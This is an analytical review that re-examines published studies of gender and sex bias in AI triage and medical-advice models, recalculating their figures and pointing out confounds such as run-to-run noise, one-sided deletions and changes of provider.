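The text-only edit made records look more urgent whether the patient became a woman or a man, and the field-only edit made them look less urgent in both cases, so neither shift can be an effect of sex. The first preprint instead took the contrast between −10 or −12 and +3.8 to mean that the field and the text influence the model in opposite directions. After we remove the shift common to both swap directions, the text-only test shows almost the same sex effect as the full swap, while the field-only test shows none. If the results for the two swap directions are independent, the published intervals imply a sex effect of about 0.7 to 1.3 for the text and −0.4 to 0.4 for the field.

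The sign of the text effect depends on which skew belongs to which direction of rewriting, and the first preprint is inconsistent about this. Its table assigns −12.3 to men rewritten as women and −10.3 to women rewritten as men, which would make the female version the more urgent one, but the preprint's average difference between the versions contradicts these labels. Men's records made up 55.3 per cent of the test set and women's 44.7 per cent, so the labels as printed would give a pooled result of 0.553 × (−12.3) + 0.447 × 10.3, or about −2.2 per 100 pairs. The published average is −0.0024 of a triage level, or −0.24 per 100 if each change is one level. Reversing the labels, as in the table above, gives −0.2.

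That average is itself misleading, because the test set contains more men's records than women's and part of the shared shift remains. If p is the proportion of men's records,

pooled rate = sex effect + (2p − 1) × shared shift

In Bordeaux, 2p − 1 is 0.107. The three tests then come out as follows, per 100 pairs:

| Test | Sex effect | Added by unequal numbers | Pooled rate | Published average difference × 100 |
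|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full swap | 1.05 | +0.03 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Text only | 1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.24 |
| Field only | 0.0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

The last two columns needn't match exactly, because the published average counts a two-level change twice. In the text-only test, the surplus of men's records hides a sex effect of about 1.0. In the field-only test, the same surplus makes a shift that affects both sexes equally look like a small disadvantage for women, and the published interval for that disadvantage, 0.0011 to 0.01, excludes zero.

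This calculation conflicts with the researchers' interpretation. The first preprint says that explicit and implicit cues (the field and the gendered words) both contribute to the disparity. The revised version says that the model is sensitive to both, but that the asymmetry emerges mainly when they are combined. The published averages appear to support the revised version, because only the full swap shows a sizable difference. After the correction, the words in the notes alone produce nearly the whole effect.

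### One version or both?

Guerra-Adames and colleagues leave it unclear whether they deleted the field or the notes from both members of each pair or only from the swapped one, and the correction can't make up for this ambiguity in the design.

The results suggest that the researchers deleted the sex field or the notes only from the swapped version of each record, so each test mixed the swap with the deletion. The full swap used the same kind of rewritten notes as the text-only test but produced a shared shift of only 0.25 points, so the rewriting can't account for the text-only test's shift of −11.3. The flip rates also suggest this. If both versions had lost the same part, they would differ in fewer places than in the full swap, yet the flip rate rose from 8.4 per cent in the full swap to 18.7 per cent in the text-only test and 31.9 per cent in the field-only test. If both versions in the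 field-only test lacked the notes, only the sex entry would differ, and a +3.8 skew in both directions would require the model to rate "F" as less urgent on men's records and "M" as less urgent on women's. It is much more likely that losing the notes changed the scores.

One-sided deletion changes what the sex effects in the table mean. Suppose that a female field adds a to the score, female markers add b, and the two effects simply add up. In the text-only test, a man's record goes from a male field and male markers to no field and female markers. A woman's record goes from a female field and female markers to no field and male markers. The woman's record has lost a female field as well as its female markers, so half the difference between the skews is b + a/2 instead of b. By the same reasoning, the field-only test gives a + b/2. With a total effect of 1.05, the possibilities are:

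| Source of the sex effect | Expected, text only | Expected, field only |
|---|---|---|
| Markers alone | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Field alone | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Both equally | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *Calculated from the results* | *1.0* | *0.0* |

The results fit "markers alone" best and "field alone" worst. The fit to "markers alone" isn't perfect, since 0.5 lies just outside the range for the field-only test. The model was trained on complete records, so it may behave differently when it has to score patients without their notes.

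A more serious problem with the estimate for the text is that subtracting a shared shift assumes that deleting the field moves men's and women's records equally. The shift is about eleven times the effect we are looking for. If the deletion alone moved women's scores by 12.3 points and men's by 10.3, it would produce a "sex effect" of 1.0 even if the markers had no effect. Such a gap could arise, for example, if different shares of the men's and women's records lie close to a boundary between two levels.

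The researchers could resolve this by also scoring the original notes without the sex field and comparing those scores with the ones for the swapped notes without the field. The difference would show the effect of the gendered words alone. This would require no new rewrites or training. Until then, the Bordeaux results favour the gendered words over the field as the source of the effect, but they don't give a reliable percentage for either.

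### Retraining on neutral records

Both tests leave the indirect wording unchanged. Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained a model on sex-neutralised records to find out whether the indirect wording alone would reproduce the gap between women and men.

The gap disappeared, and the researchers conclude that explicit sex markers mediate the asymmetry. Here "explicit" covers both the field and the gendered words, unlike in the first preprint.

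This is the study's best evidence about indirect wording. Language models can often infer a patient's sex from clinical text without gendered words, so the retrained model may well have had enough information to recreate the gap. It didn't, perhaps because inferring the patient's sex would hardly have improved its predictions of urgency.

However, the test was easier to pass because the researchers had excluded records that mentioned sex-specific conditions, which are among the strongest clues to sex in medical text. A hospital that neutralised all its records would keep those cases, and a model trained on its records could rely more on indirect wording. The retraining also removed both the field and the markers, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed to the effect.

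### From the model to the nurse

One argument for treating the model's bias as the nurses' bias is that it varies with the nurse. In their earlier study, Guerra-Adames and colleagues found a larger disadvantage for female patients when the nurse was a woman or the patient reported more pain, and a smaller one when the nurse had more experience. In the revised version of the later study, the pattern also depends on whether the nurse and the patient are the same sex. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has captured stable features of the records rather than random artefacts.

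We would expect a link with experience if inexperienced nurses rely more on stereotypes. But the differences between groups of nurses could also come from the length and style of their notes. A note full of "elle" and feminine endings gives the rewriting model more to change than one written in abbreviations, and larger edits tend to change more scores. Experienced nurses may also have seen different patients, since the hospital didn't assign patients to nurses at random for the study.

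The records leave out much of what nurses use to judge urgency, such as a patient's tone of voice, visible distress and demeanour. If women and men with the same written symptoms differed in these ways, a model trained on the nurses' scores could learn to use sex as a proxy for what the nurses observed. The first preprint lists the missing information as a limitation but still describes its findings as compelling evidence that triage systematically disadvantages women. The revised version withdraws that claim, calls the effects small and limited to documentation, and presents the work as a feasibility study that can generate hypotheses about nurses' decisions.

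With 72,444 pairs, even a very small effect will be statistically significant, but it may not be important. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, a study of more than 30,000 visits in Jerusalem, found statistically significant differences between women and men in how long they waited for triage, but they were too small to plausibly affect care. That study measured waiting times rather than triage scores, and a patient moved from level 2 to level 3 could face a much longer delay than those differences. We can't infer from an average shift of 0.011 of a level how many patients are moved this way or whether it harms them. Guerra-Adames and colleagues accept that their results do not establish clinically meaningful undertriage, which would require checking the model's scores against clinicians' own judgements.

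## Clinical vignettes: sex words, names and blinding

A hospital can describe each patient to a general-purpose model and ask for a triage score, instead of training a model on its own nurses' scores. Young and Matthews tested five such models in *EQUITRIAGE* (May 2026), using vignettes, or short patient descriptions, that they built from the structured entries of an emergency database in Boston.

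In one pair, Keisha and "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" have the same clinical details, including abdominal pain, rapid breathing and a pain level of 8. The text comes from a template rather than a language model's rewrite, so the swap can't have introduced stray edits. But the vignettes contain no nurse's note, so "she" and "her" rarely appear. The experiment can therefore compare a stated sex with a name, but it can't test gender cues in running prose, which seemed to matter in Bordeaux.

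Young and Matthews swapped the name and the sex word together in 9,346 vignettes. They also ran a "blind" version of every pair, without name, age or sex. In the table, "ratio" means the female-to-male ratio of unfavourable flips. The pooled rate is calculated from the published flip rates and ratios, and a positive figure means a net disadvantage for the female version.

| Model | Flip rate, full swap | Ratio | Pooled rate per 100 pairs | Flip rate, blind | Ratio, blind |
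|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates of up to 5 per cent to chance. All five rates for the full swap exceed that threshold, so they conclude that every model is systematically sensitive to gender. The blind results undermine that conclusion for most of the models.

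### The same text, scored twice

The paper's appendix prints Keisha's blinded vignette, which contains only her complaint, vital signs, history and medications. DeShawn's entries are the same, so his blinded vignette is identical. Each model therefore scored the same text twice for each blinded pair, yet DeepSeek's two scores differed in 11.9 per cent of pairs and Nemotron's in 63.5 per cent.

If blinding makes the two versions of a vignette identical, no model can respond to a gender difference between them. Any remaining flips must come from randomness in the system, unless some blinded vignettes still contained a gender cue. Gemini's results make that unlikely, because it scored the same blinded texts and changed only 0.5 per cent of its answers. Young and Matthews, however, treat blinding as an intervention that lowered the flip rates of Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano, left DeepSeek's unchanged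 and raised Nemotron's.

All the models ran at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most probable next token, but hosted models still vary at this setting. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, describes the remaining variation as limited to items on which two options are almost equally probable. One different choice can then change the rest of the answer. The amount of variation also differs between models. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9 per cent for a small Llama model.

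Young and Matthews measured repeat-run noise only for Gemini. They scored 500 vignettes twice, and the scores differed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs (0.4 per cent). They infer from this that all the effects they observed reflect differences in the input. They leave testing the other four models to future work, although their blinded pairs already provide 9,346 repeats for each model.

The blind flip rate only approximates the noise in the full swap, because a vignette without an age gives the model less information and may make its answers vary more. Nemotron must be noisier on blinded vignettes, since it changed more answers on identical texts than on swapped ones. Even so, DeepSeek and Mistral probably change roughly one answer in eight when they score any vignette twice, so their flip rates aren't evidence that they respond to gender. About half of GPT-4.1-Nano's flips could be noise. Only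 Gemini's flip rate clearly exceeds its noise, and without a paraphrase baseline we can't say how much of the excess is due to gender.

Nemotron's answers are close to arbitrary. If a model gives level k with probability p_k, two independent runs disagree with probability 1 − Σ p_k². For a model that picks uniformly at random among three levels, that is 67 per cent, only slightly higher than Nemotron's rate on the blinded vignettes.

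More runs per vignette would reduce the problem. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of triage tools for patients, ran each of 40 vignettes 20 times and recorded how often the most common answer came up. Gourabathina and colleagues queried each model three times and took the majority answer. If a model gives its usual score in 94 per cent of runs and an adjacent one in the rest, two single runs disagree 11 per cent of the time, but two majority answers, each taken from three runs, disagree only about 2 per cent of the time.

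### Why the directional effect survives

Noise inflates the flip rate, but it doesn't bias the pooled rate. Suppose that a patient is on the border between two levels. The model gives the female version the less urgent level with probability p_F and the male version with probability p_M. If the two runs are independent, then

- only the female version is less urgent with probability p_F(1 − p_M)
- only the male version is less urgent with probability p_M(1 − p_F)

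The difference between these two rates is p_F − p_M, the shift in probability that the swap caused. Their sum is the flip rate. If both probabilities are 0.5, the flip rate is 50 per cent and the pooled rate is zero. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the flip rate is 52 per cent and the pooled rate is 20 per cent. A large bias can therefore add little to the flip rate of a noisy model.

DeepSeek shows this pattern. Its flip rate was the same with and without gender cues, but with the cues, about two thirds of the flips went against the female version. Young and Matthews' interval for DeepSeek's ratio corresponds to a pooled rate of about 3.7 to 5.0 per 100 pairs. This is good evidence of a bias against women. The rate is about four times the rate in Bordeaux, but the samples differ because Young and Matthews deliberately included many more of the most urgent patients than a hospital normally sees.

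By the pooled rate, Nemotron also shows a net disadvantage for the male version of 1.8 per 100 pairs, with a wide interval of about 0.4 to 3.0. This is about the size of Gemini's disadvantage for the female version. Young and Matthews call Nemotron's asymmetry small because its ratio of 0.92 is close to 1, but the ratio doesn't account for how many flips Nemotron makes. Mistral's ratio was 0.92 with gender cues and 0.93 on identical texts, so its results show no sign of a gender effect.

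In both DeepSeek and Gemini, the bias was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent in 91 chest-pain pairs and the male version less urgent in 10. If chest pain made up an eighth of the sample, as the design intended, the net disadvantage to women was about 7 per 100 chest-pain pairs. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. Across all complaints, Gemini's ratio rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over. Deaths from heart attacks follow the opposite pattern, with younger women faring worst relative to men.

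A hospital that only compared outcomes between groups could miss DeepSeek's bias. Among patients DeepSeek gave the same score, the shares of women and men later admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The difference can be this small despite the bias because moving a few patients in a hundred to an adjacent score barely changes the admission rate at either score.

### The sex word or the name

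Young and Matthews then changed the cues one at a time, for the two models with a bias against women:

| Change to the original vignette | Gemini flip rate | Gemini ratio | DeepSeek flip rate | DeepSeek ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and sex word swapped | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Sex word swapped, name kept | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name replaced, gender kept | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
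| Name and sex word removed, age kept | 18.0% | 0.95 | 12.9% | 1.25 |

They conclude that the same bias arises in opposite ways in the two models. In DeepSeek, the sex word alone produces a bias, and names have no directional effect. In Gemini, neither cue alone disadvantages women, so the bias must come from the combination.

Neither conclusion about names follows, because the name-only test replaces each name with another of the same gender, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. No pair contains both a female and a male version, so the test's ratio can't compare the two. At most, it compares results from women's vignettes with results from men's. To measure the effect of a name's gender, Young and Matthews would have needed vignettes in which the name doesn't match the stated sex, such as "DeShawn, 59-year-old female".

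We can still estimate the effect of the name's gender by subtraction, because the full swap changes both the sex word and the name's gender, while the second test changes only the word. For DeepSeek, the pooled rates are 4.4 and 2.4 per 100 pairs, which leaves about 2 for the name's gender, with an interval of roughly 1 to 3. The sex word would then account for slightly more than half of the bias and the name for the rest. In the name-only control, a new name of the same gender had no directional effect on DeepSeek, so the extra bias probably comes from the name's gender rather than from changing the name.

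The same subtraction for Gemini gives 0 for the sex word and 1.7 for the name, without requiring a special interaction. But Gemini's figures are less reliable, because its single-cue tests ran through a different provider from the full swap. Young and Matthews collected 28,038 Gemini answers for these tests, one per altered vignette. They had no complete new set of answers to the original vignettes, so they must have compared the altered ones with the first provider's answers to the originals.

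The change of provider probably explains why Gemini's flip rate was higher when one cue changed than when both did. The flip rate was between 18 and 19.2 per cent in all three tests, whatever the edit, which suggests a common cause such as the provider change, whereas Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name stabilises the model's answer. If the second provider also gave generally higher or lower urgency scores than the first, this could distort the ratios, unless the sample had equal numbers of women and men. Existing data could settle the matter, because the repeat-run test scored 500 original vignettes through the second provider. Comparing those scores with the first provider's would show how many answers change with the provider alone.

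### What the age-preserving test compares

Young and Matthews also conclude from the last row of the table that DeepSeek's remaining bias comes from age. Its ratio was 1.25 when they removed the name and sex word but kept the age, and 1.00 when they removed the age as well.

However, the 1.00 comes from comparing two blinded vignettes, whereas the 1.25 comes from comparing a blinded vignette with its original, which still states the patient's name and sex. If Young and Matthews had blinded both vignettes in each pair and kept the age, the two texts would again have been identical, because Keisha and DeShawn are both 59.

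We would expect a ratio above 1 if the only bias is in the originals. Write F, M and N for the average scores of the female, male and neutral versions. Women's originals give F − N and men's give N − M. With equal numbers of each and similar effects in both, the average is (F − M) / 2, whatever the value of N. Half of DeepSeek's full effect is 2.2 per 100 pairs, and a ratio of 1.25 corresponds to about 1.4, with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.2. This assumes that the blinded copy stands in for the opposite sex when the ratio is calculated. If so, the test gives no evidence that a blinded DeepSeek still disadvantages women through their age.

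Blinding thus removes the difference within these pairs by construction. It would do less for a real record whose notes contain indirect gender cues. It can also reduce accuracy. With full blinding, DeepSeek's weighted kappa against the nurses' scores fell from 0.535 to 0.446, perhaps because the model no longer had the patient's age, while Gemini's hardly changed.

### Telling the model to be fair

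Young and Matthews also tried two changes to the instructions. One told the model to base its score only on clinical severity and not to let age, gender, race or name influence it. The other asked for step-by-step reasoning. Converting their results into pooled rates gives:

| Model | Standard prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +4.4 | +4.1 | +8.6 |
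| Gemini-3-Flash | +1.7 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | +0.5 | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | −1.8 | −1.0 | −3.4 |

The margin of error is about 0.7 either way for the lowest flip rates in the table and 1.6 for the highest. The fairness instruction seems to have reduced Gemini's bias, but it made almost no difference to DeepSeek's. GPT-4.1-Nano showed no clear bias under the standard prompt, but with the fairness instruction it disadvantaged the male version about as much as DeepSeek disadvantaged the female version.

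Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7 to 34.3 per cent with the fairness instruction, which Young and Matthews interpret as greater sensitivity to gender. The model's directional effect remained within the margin of error, so the extra flips may only be noise. According to the appendix, the standard prompt also explains that level 1 is the most urgent and asks for a brief justification. The fairness prompt does neither, and either omission could have changed how the models answered.

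Step-by-step reasoning doubled DeepSeek's directional effect. Its ratio still fell from 2.15 to 1.35, because the flip rate rose to 57.5 per cent and so many flips in both directions diluted the ratio. The gap between the shares of female and male vignettes that DeepSeek placed in the two most urgent levels rose from 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points, which confirms that the bias grew.

With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini gave 93 per cent of patients the most urgent level, so its result of zero is not a sign of fairness. Young and Matthews think that listing risk factors made the models overestimate urgency. A technical fault could also produce this result. The prompt numbers its steps from 1 and the answers had a length limit, so a program that took the first digit from an unfinished answer would record a 1, the most urgent level.

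### When the stated sex changes the diagnosis

A stated sex can also lower urgency by changing what the model thinks is wrong. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, tested this with one text and many runs, the reverse of Young and Matthews' design. The patient reports two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. A final sentence gives an age and usually a sex, as in "I'm a 25-year-old woman". Wong ran each version 30 times on three models and counted how often they sent the patient to an emergency room:

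| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

These gaps are far too large to be random variation between runs, but they come from a single description of symptoms. The low temperature of 0.3 also exaggerates them. If the referral were a single choice between two answers, Claude's referral rates of 97 and 7 per cent at age 25 would become about 73 and 31 per cent at a temperature of 1.

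Wong attributes the gap to *diagnostic substitution*. The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull, which can come from a tumour, a blood clot or idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which has no identifiable cause. According to Wong, the models diagnose IIH in young women and then judge an outpatient appointment sufficient. Gemini diagnosed IIH in all 60 runs for women of 25 and 38, but in 77 per cent of runs for men of 25 and 27 per cent for men of 38. At 65, when IIH is rare, the models no longer diagnosed it in women and the gap disappeared.

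The diagnosis can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4-mini named IIH for 67 per cent of the 25-year-old women and 53 per cent of the men, a 14-point difference, but the referral rates differed by 60 points. It referred two thirds of the men but mentioned a mass or tumour for only a third of them, and for none of the women. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87 per cent of the 38-year-old women and still sent all of them to an emergency room. Wong could have tested the explanation more directly by giving the models the diagnosis and varying only the sex.

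The association between IIH and women is real. *Sex, metabolism and social disadvantage in idiopathic intracranial hypertension*, a review, reports that women make up 85 to 91 per cent of patients and that, in one population, the incidence in women was about 11 times that in men. A model that ignored this would be worse at diagnosis. It is less clear whether the likelier diagnosis justifies treating the case as less urgent.

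*Etiology of Papilledema in Patients in the Eye Clinic Setting* offers some evidence that it does. Papilloedema is swelling of the optic nerve caused by raised pressure in the skull. Of the clinic's patients with papilloedema of unknown cause, 87 per cent had IIH. According to the study, IIH usually needs less urgent evaluation than a tumour or clot unless the swelling is severe, and the probability of a critical diagnosis can help determine how urgently to scan a patient.

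However, doctors can diagnose IIH only after ruling out the dangerous causes. *Idiopathic Intracranial Hypertension*, an article for orthoptists, summarises 2018 consensus guidelines that call for a brain scan and imaging of the veins within 24 hours. Dangerous causes may also be more common in emergency departments than in eye clinics. *Neuroimaging outcomes in suspected papilledema* found a mass, a build-up of fluid or a clot in about one in five of 225 emergency patients.

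A calculation with invented numbers shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose that dangerous causes are equally common in men and women, and that among men with these symptoms they are twice as common as IIH. The chance that a man has a dangerous cause is then 2 in 3. If IIH is 11 times as common in women, a woman's chance is 2 in 13, or about 15 per cent. The stated sex changes the probability a great deal, but 15 per cent is still high enough to justify a prompt scan. If men were sent to hospital and women to a routine appointment, treatment would be delayed for as many women with tumours and clots as there were men whose tumours and clots were found promptly.

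Wong had no clinicians judge the case and accepts that the study can't show which referral rate is correct. The models could choose only an emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. When they recommended an appointment for a woman, they often also called for urgent evaluation, so part of the gap may reflect differences in where the patient should go rather than how soon.

### Clear and ambiguous cases

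A patient's stated sex can change a diagnosis more when the symptoms are ambiguous. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* with 1,152 vignettes and ten models from five families. A header described the patient, for example as "an adolescent woman from a low-income background", and also gave race, language and place of residence. The clinical text below it referred to the patient as "they". The gender cue is an explicit word, despite the phrase "Implicit Bias" in the title.

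Half the vignettes described clear anorexia nervosa, and the models diagnosed it almost every time, whatever the header. The other half were ambiguous, and the diagnoses then differed by sex:

| Diagnosis in ambiguous cases | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Anorexia nervosa | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Major depression | 37.4% | 49.1% |
| Anything else | 45.1% | 21.1% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the two published rates. It includes other eating disorders, so the models may have recognised an eating problem in many of the women without calling it anorexia. The direction of the difference is surprising, because the stereotypical patient with anorexia is a young woman. McCalla and colleagues suggest that training against gender stereotypes may have overcorrected, but they didn't test this. Two of the smaller models, from Llama and Mistral, diagnosed anorexia more often in women.

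The averages hide large differences by race. The models diagnosed anorexia in 1 per cent of Latino men and 13.8 per cent of Latina women, the reverse of the overall pattern. For the other groups combined, the rates calculated from the published counts are about 39 per cent for men and 19 per cent for women. The models never diagnosed depression in 720 answers about white women, compared with a calculated rate of about 50 per cent for white men. A rate of zero across ten models is a reason to check that the white women's vignettes had the same clinical text as the others.

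The patient's sex may have affected the models' probabilities even in the clear cases. As with the biographies of professors and nurses, a shift in probability rarely changes a confident answer, so an audit that uses only textbook cases will find little bias.

### Proxy variables

In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added sentences about 32 circumstances, such as insurance, living situation and means of transport, to emergency cases and measured how GPT-4o-mini's urgency scores changed. Such details might also act as indirect cues to sex, but Zhang didn't test this. Every prompt stated the patient's gender, so the model didn't need to infer it, and Zhang didn't report results separately for women and men.

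One of the sentences contains its own gender cue. To describe arrival by private car, Zhang wrote that the patient came "after recognizing his symptoms promptly", while the matching sentence about an ambulance has no pronoun. In a woman's record, "his" contradicts the stated gender, so the measured effect of transport may be partly due to the pronoun.

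## Patient messages, chats and care records

Young and Matthews' template gives every patient the same kind of sentence, so it leaves little room for indirect gender cues. People who write to a doctor choose which symptoms to mention, how much to say about work or family, and how worried to sound, and women and men may differ in all of these. Changing "she" to "he" leaves any such differences in the text.

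### Original and stated gender

Pan (2025), in *Evaluating Differences in GPT-4 Treatment by Gender in Healthcare Applications*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looked for the source of gender differences in GPT-4's medical advice. Pan gave the model medical questions and their gender-swapped copies, and people rated the answers. Each version has an original gender, that of the actual patient, and a stated gender, the one its wording now gives. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-4 advises emergency care in these shares of its answers:

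| Original patient | Version about a woman | Version about a man |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 20% | 21% |
| Man | 29% | 30% |

Changing the stated gender moves the share by only 1 point. Women's and men's questions differ by 9 points even when they state the same gender. If c is the difference that follows the original gender and m the difference that follows the stated gender, the gap between men's and women's questions is

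- c + m = 10 points in the original wording
- c = 9 points without the gendered words, if a neutral version falls midway between the other two
- c − m = 8 points after the swap

If the markers caused the whole gap, it would disappear along with the gendered words, and the swap would reverse it.

Pan found that GPT-4's answers differed by the patient's original gender. The model more often recommended supportive resources for women and emergency care for men. This makes the content of the questions a more likely cause than the textual markers. Content here includes the complaint, the medical history, the tone and any gendered words that the swap missed.

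A difference of this kind could also be appropriate. The swap compares two versions of one question, but c compares questions about different people. If the men's questions were more often about chest pain and the women's about long-term fatigue, a good doctor would also send more of the men to hospital. Pan's finding on urgency is harder to explain this way. GPT-4 tended to downplay urgency for female patients and escalate it for male patients. Milder complaints among the women wouldn't explain answers that were too relaxed for those complaints. This holds only if the raters judged each answer against its question, not against the other answers.

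A model's advice to go to hospital can differ by gender even when its severity ratings barely change. In Wong's headache test, Claude advised far more of the 25-year-old men than of the women to go to an emergency room, but its severity scores stayed between 7 and 8 out of 10 in every version.

Pan then tested whether language models could replace the human raters. The models' ratings differed from people's, particularly on errors and relative urgency, which is a reason for caution about studies that use models as raters.

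### Changing the tone and format of messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used 147 health questions from a Reddit forum and 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a patient's question. GPT-4 generated the summaries, so only the Reddit posts are messages that people wrote themselves.

The researchers altered each text in nine ways. Llama 3 8B made four of the alterations, which changed the patient's gender or tone, as in the MedPerturb benchmark. Simple scripts made formatting changes, such as adding white space or typing errors. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version. Llama 3 8B then classified the answers on MedPerturb's three questions, about home care, clinic visits and further resources. The researchers checked these classifications by hand.

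The table gives results for advice on managing at home. The figures are percentage points above the change seen when a model answered the unaltered text again. An error is a change towards home care for a patient who clinicians thought needed more than that.

| Change to the text | Advice changed | Changed towards home care | Errors of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
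| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The formatting changes serve as a rough control because they carry no information about gender. Putting a message in lower case shifted as much advice towards home care as swapping the patient's gender did. These averages are therefore weak evidence that the models reacted to gender in particular. They could still mask a directional effect, because the swap changed some patients from women to men and others from men to women.

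The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 per cent increase in suggestions to manage at home, but those figures count changes in either direction. Changes towards home care came to between 1.0 and 6.5 points, and this isn't a net increase either, because it leaves out changes away from home care. Overall accuracy on these cases did not fall, which suggests that some of the changes away from home care corrected earlier mistakes.

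### What happened to the gap between women and men

Gourabathina and colleagues grouped patients by their original gender, so a woman's message still counted as hers after the gender swap. With most of the changes to the messages, the models were more likely to stop recommending a clinic visit for women than for men, including women who needed one. With extra white space, the models made about 7 per cent more errors for women.

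According to MIT News, the models were still more likely to tell women than men to manage at home even after the researchers removed all gender cues. We would expect this if the gap came from the content of the messages, as in Pan's thesis. A model might have inferred the patient's sex from that content, but the women might also have had different complaints.

Comparing the advice with clinicians' judgements only partly solves that problem. The error rate divides the number of patients wrongly steered away from care by all patients with a clinician's judgement, including those who needed no care. Suppose that 80 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men needed care, and that a model steered one in ten of the patients in need away from it in each group. The error rate would be 8 per cent for women and 6 per cent for men, even though the model was equally likely to make this error for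 women and men who needed care. Dividing by the number of patients who needed care would remove this difference.

The researchers also asked each model to guess the patient's gender from the neutral text, then compared the patients it guessed were women with those it guessed were men. They again found gaps, and concluded that a model's perception of the patient is key to understanding its bias. The comparison can't establish this, because the guess itself depends on what the text says. A model may guess that a patient with migraine is a woman and also consider migraine manageable at home. Its advice would then differ between the two groups even if the guess had no influence on it.

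A separate test on diagnosis gives some evidence that the markers have an effect. Gourabathina and colleagues used 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, with an AI agent playing the patient in some versions. Where a model was more accurate for one sex, formatting changes tended to leave the gap in place, but swapping the patient's gender or removing gendered words narrowed it. In the notation above, the gap goes from c + m to c when the gendered words are removed and to c − m after the swap, so a mixture of content and markers could produce this pattern.

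Removing gender also lowered diagnostic accuracy by 7.3 to 8.5 points, depending on the format of the conversation. Most of this loss probably has little to do with gender, because adding white space lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 6.7 to 9.1 points.

### Uncertain and colorful messages

The changes in tone test an indirect cue to gender. Gourabathina and colleagues chose uncertain and colorful language partly because earlier research had associated both with women writers. They applied each tone to every patient's messages, so the results show the effect of writing this way, not whether women in the sample wrote this way.

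Colorful language had the largest effect, but it was also the largest edit, adding about 17 or 18 words to the average message, compared with 7 for the uncertain tone and almost none for the gender swap. In Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of MedPerturb, it was still the only rewrite that changed any model's answers significantly more than a paraphrase of the same size did.

If women do write more colorful messages, this sensitivity to tone could affect them more often than men, even if the model doesn't identify anyone's gender. Whether that would be unfair depends on what a doctor can learn from the tone. Exclamations such as "wow" probably give no information about the illness, but a patient who is unsure whether a pain is getting worse gives the doctor different information from one who is certain.

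### Summaries of social-care records

In a care record, a professional writes the indirect wording. Rickman used social workers' descriptions of 361 women and 256 men who received care from a London council and whose average age was 82.5. Four models summarised the original and the gender-swapped version of each description at six length settings. Each model produced 3,702 summaries of female versions and 3,702 of male versions. Both versions of each description described the same needs, so real differences between women and men can't explain a consistent difference in the summaries.

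Llama 3, in its 8-billion-parameter version, showed no significant differences in sentiment, topics or individual words. Two models from 2019, BART and T5, showed some. Gemma, a Google model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, differed most:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
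| Physical appearance terms | 1,832 | 2,014 |
| Subjective terms | 22,143 | 22,153 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" is common because Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". A man's summary was more likely to start with the man himself. Gemma also tended to name men's problems more directly. In one pair of summaries, it listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 for the man, but only "health complications" for the woman. It described some men as having a "complex medical history", and the matching women as having just a medical history or as managing well "despite" their limitations.

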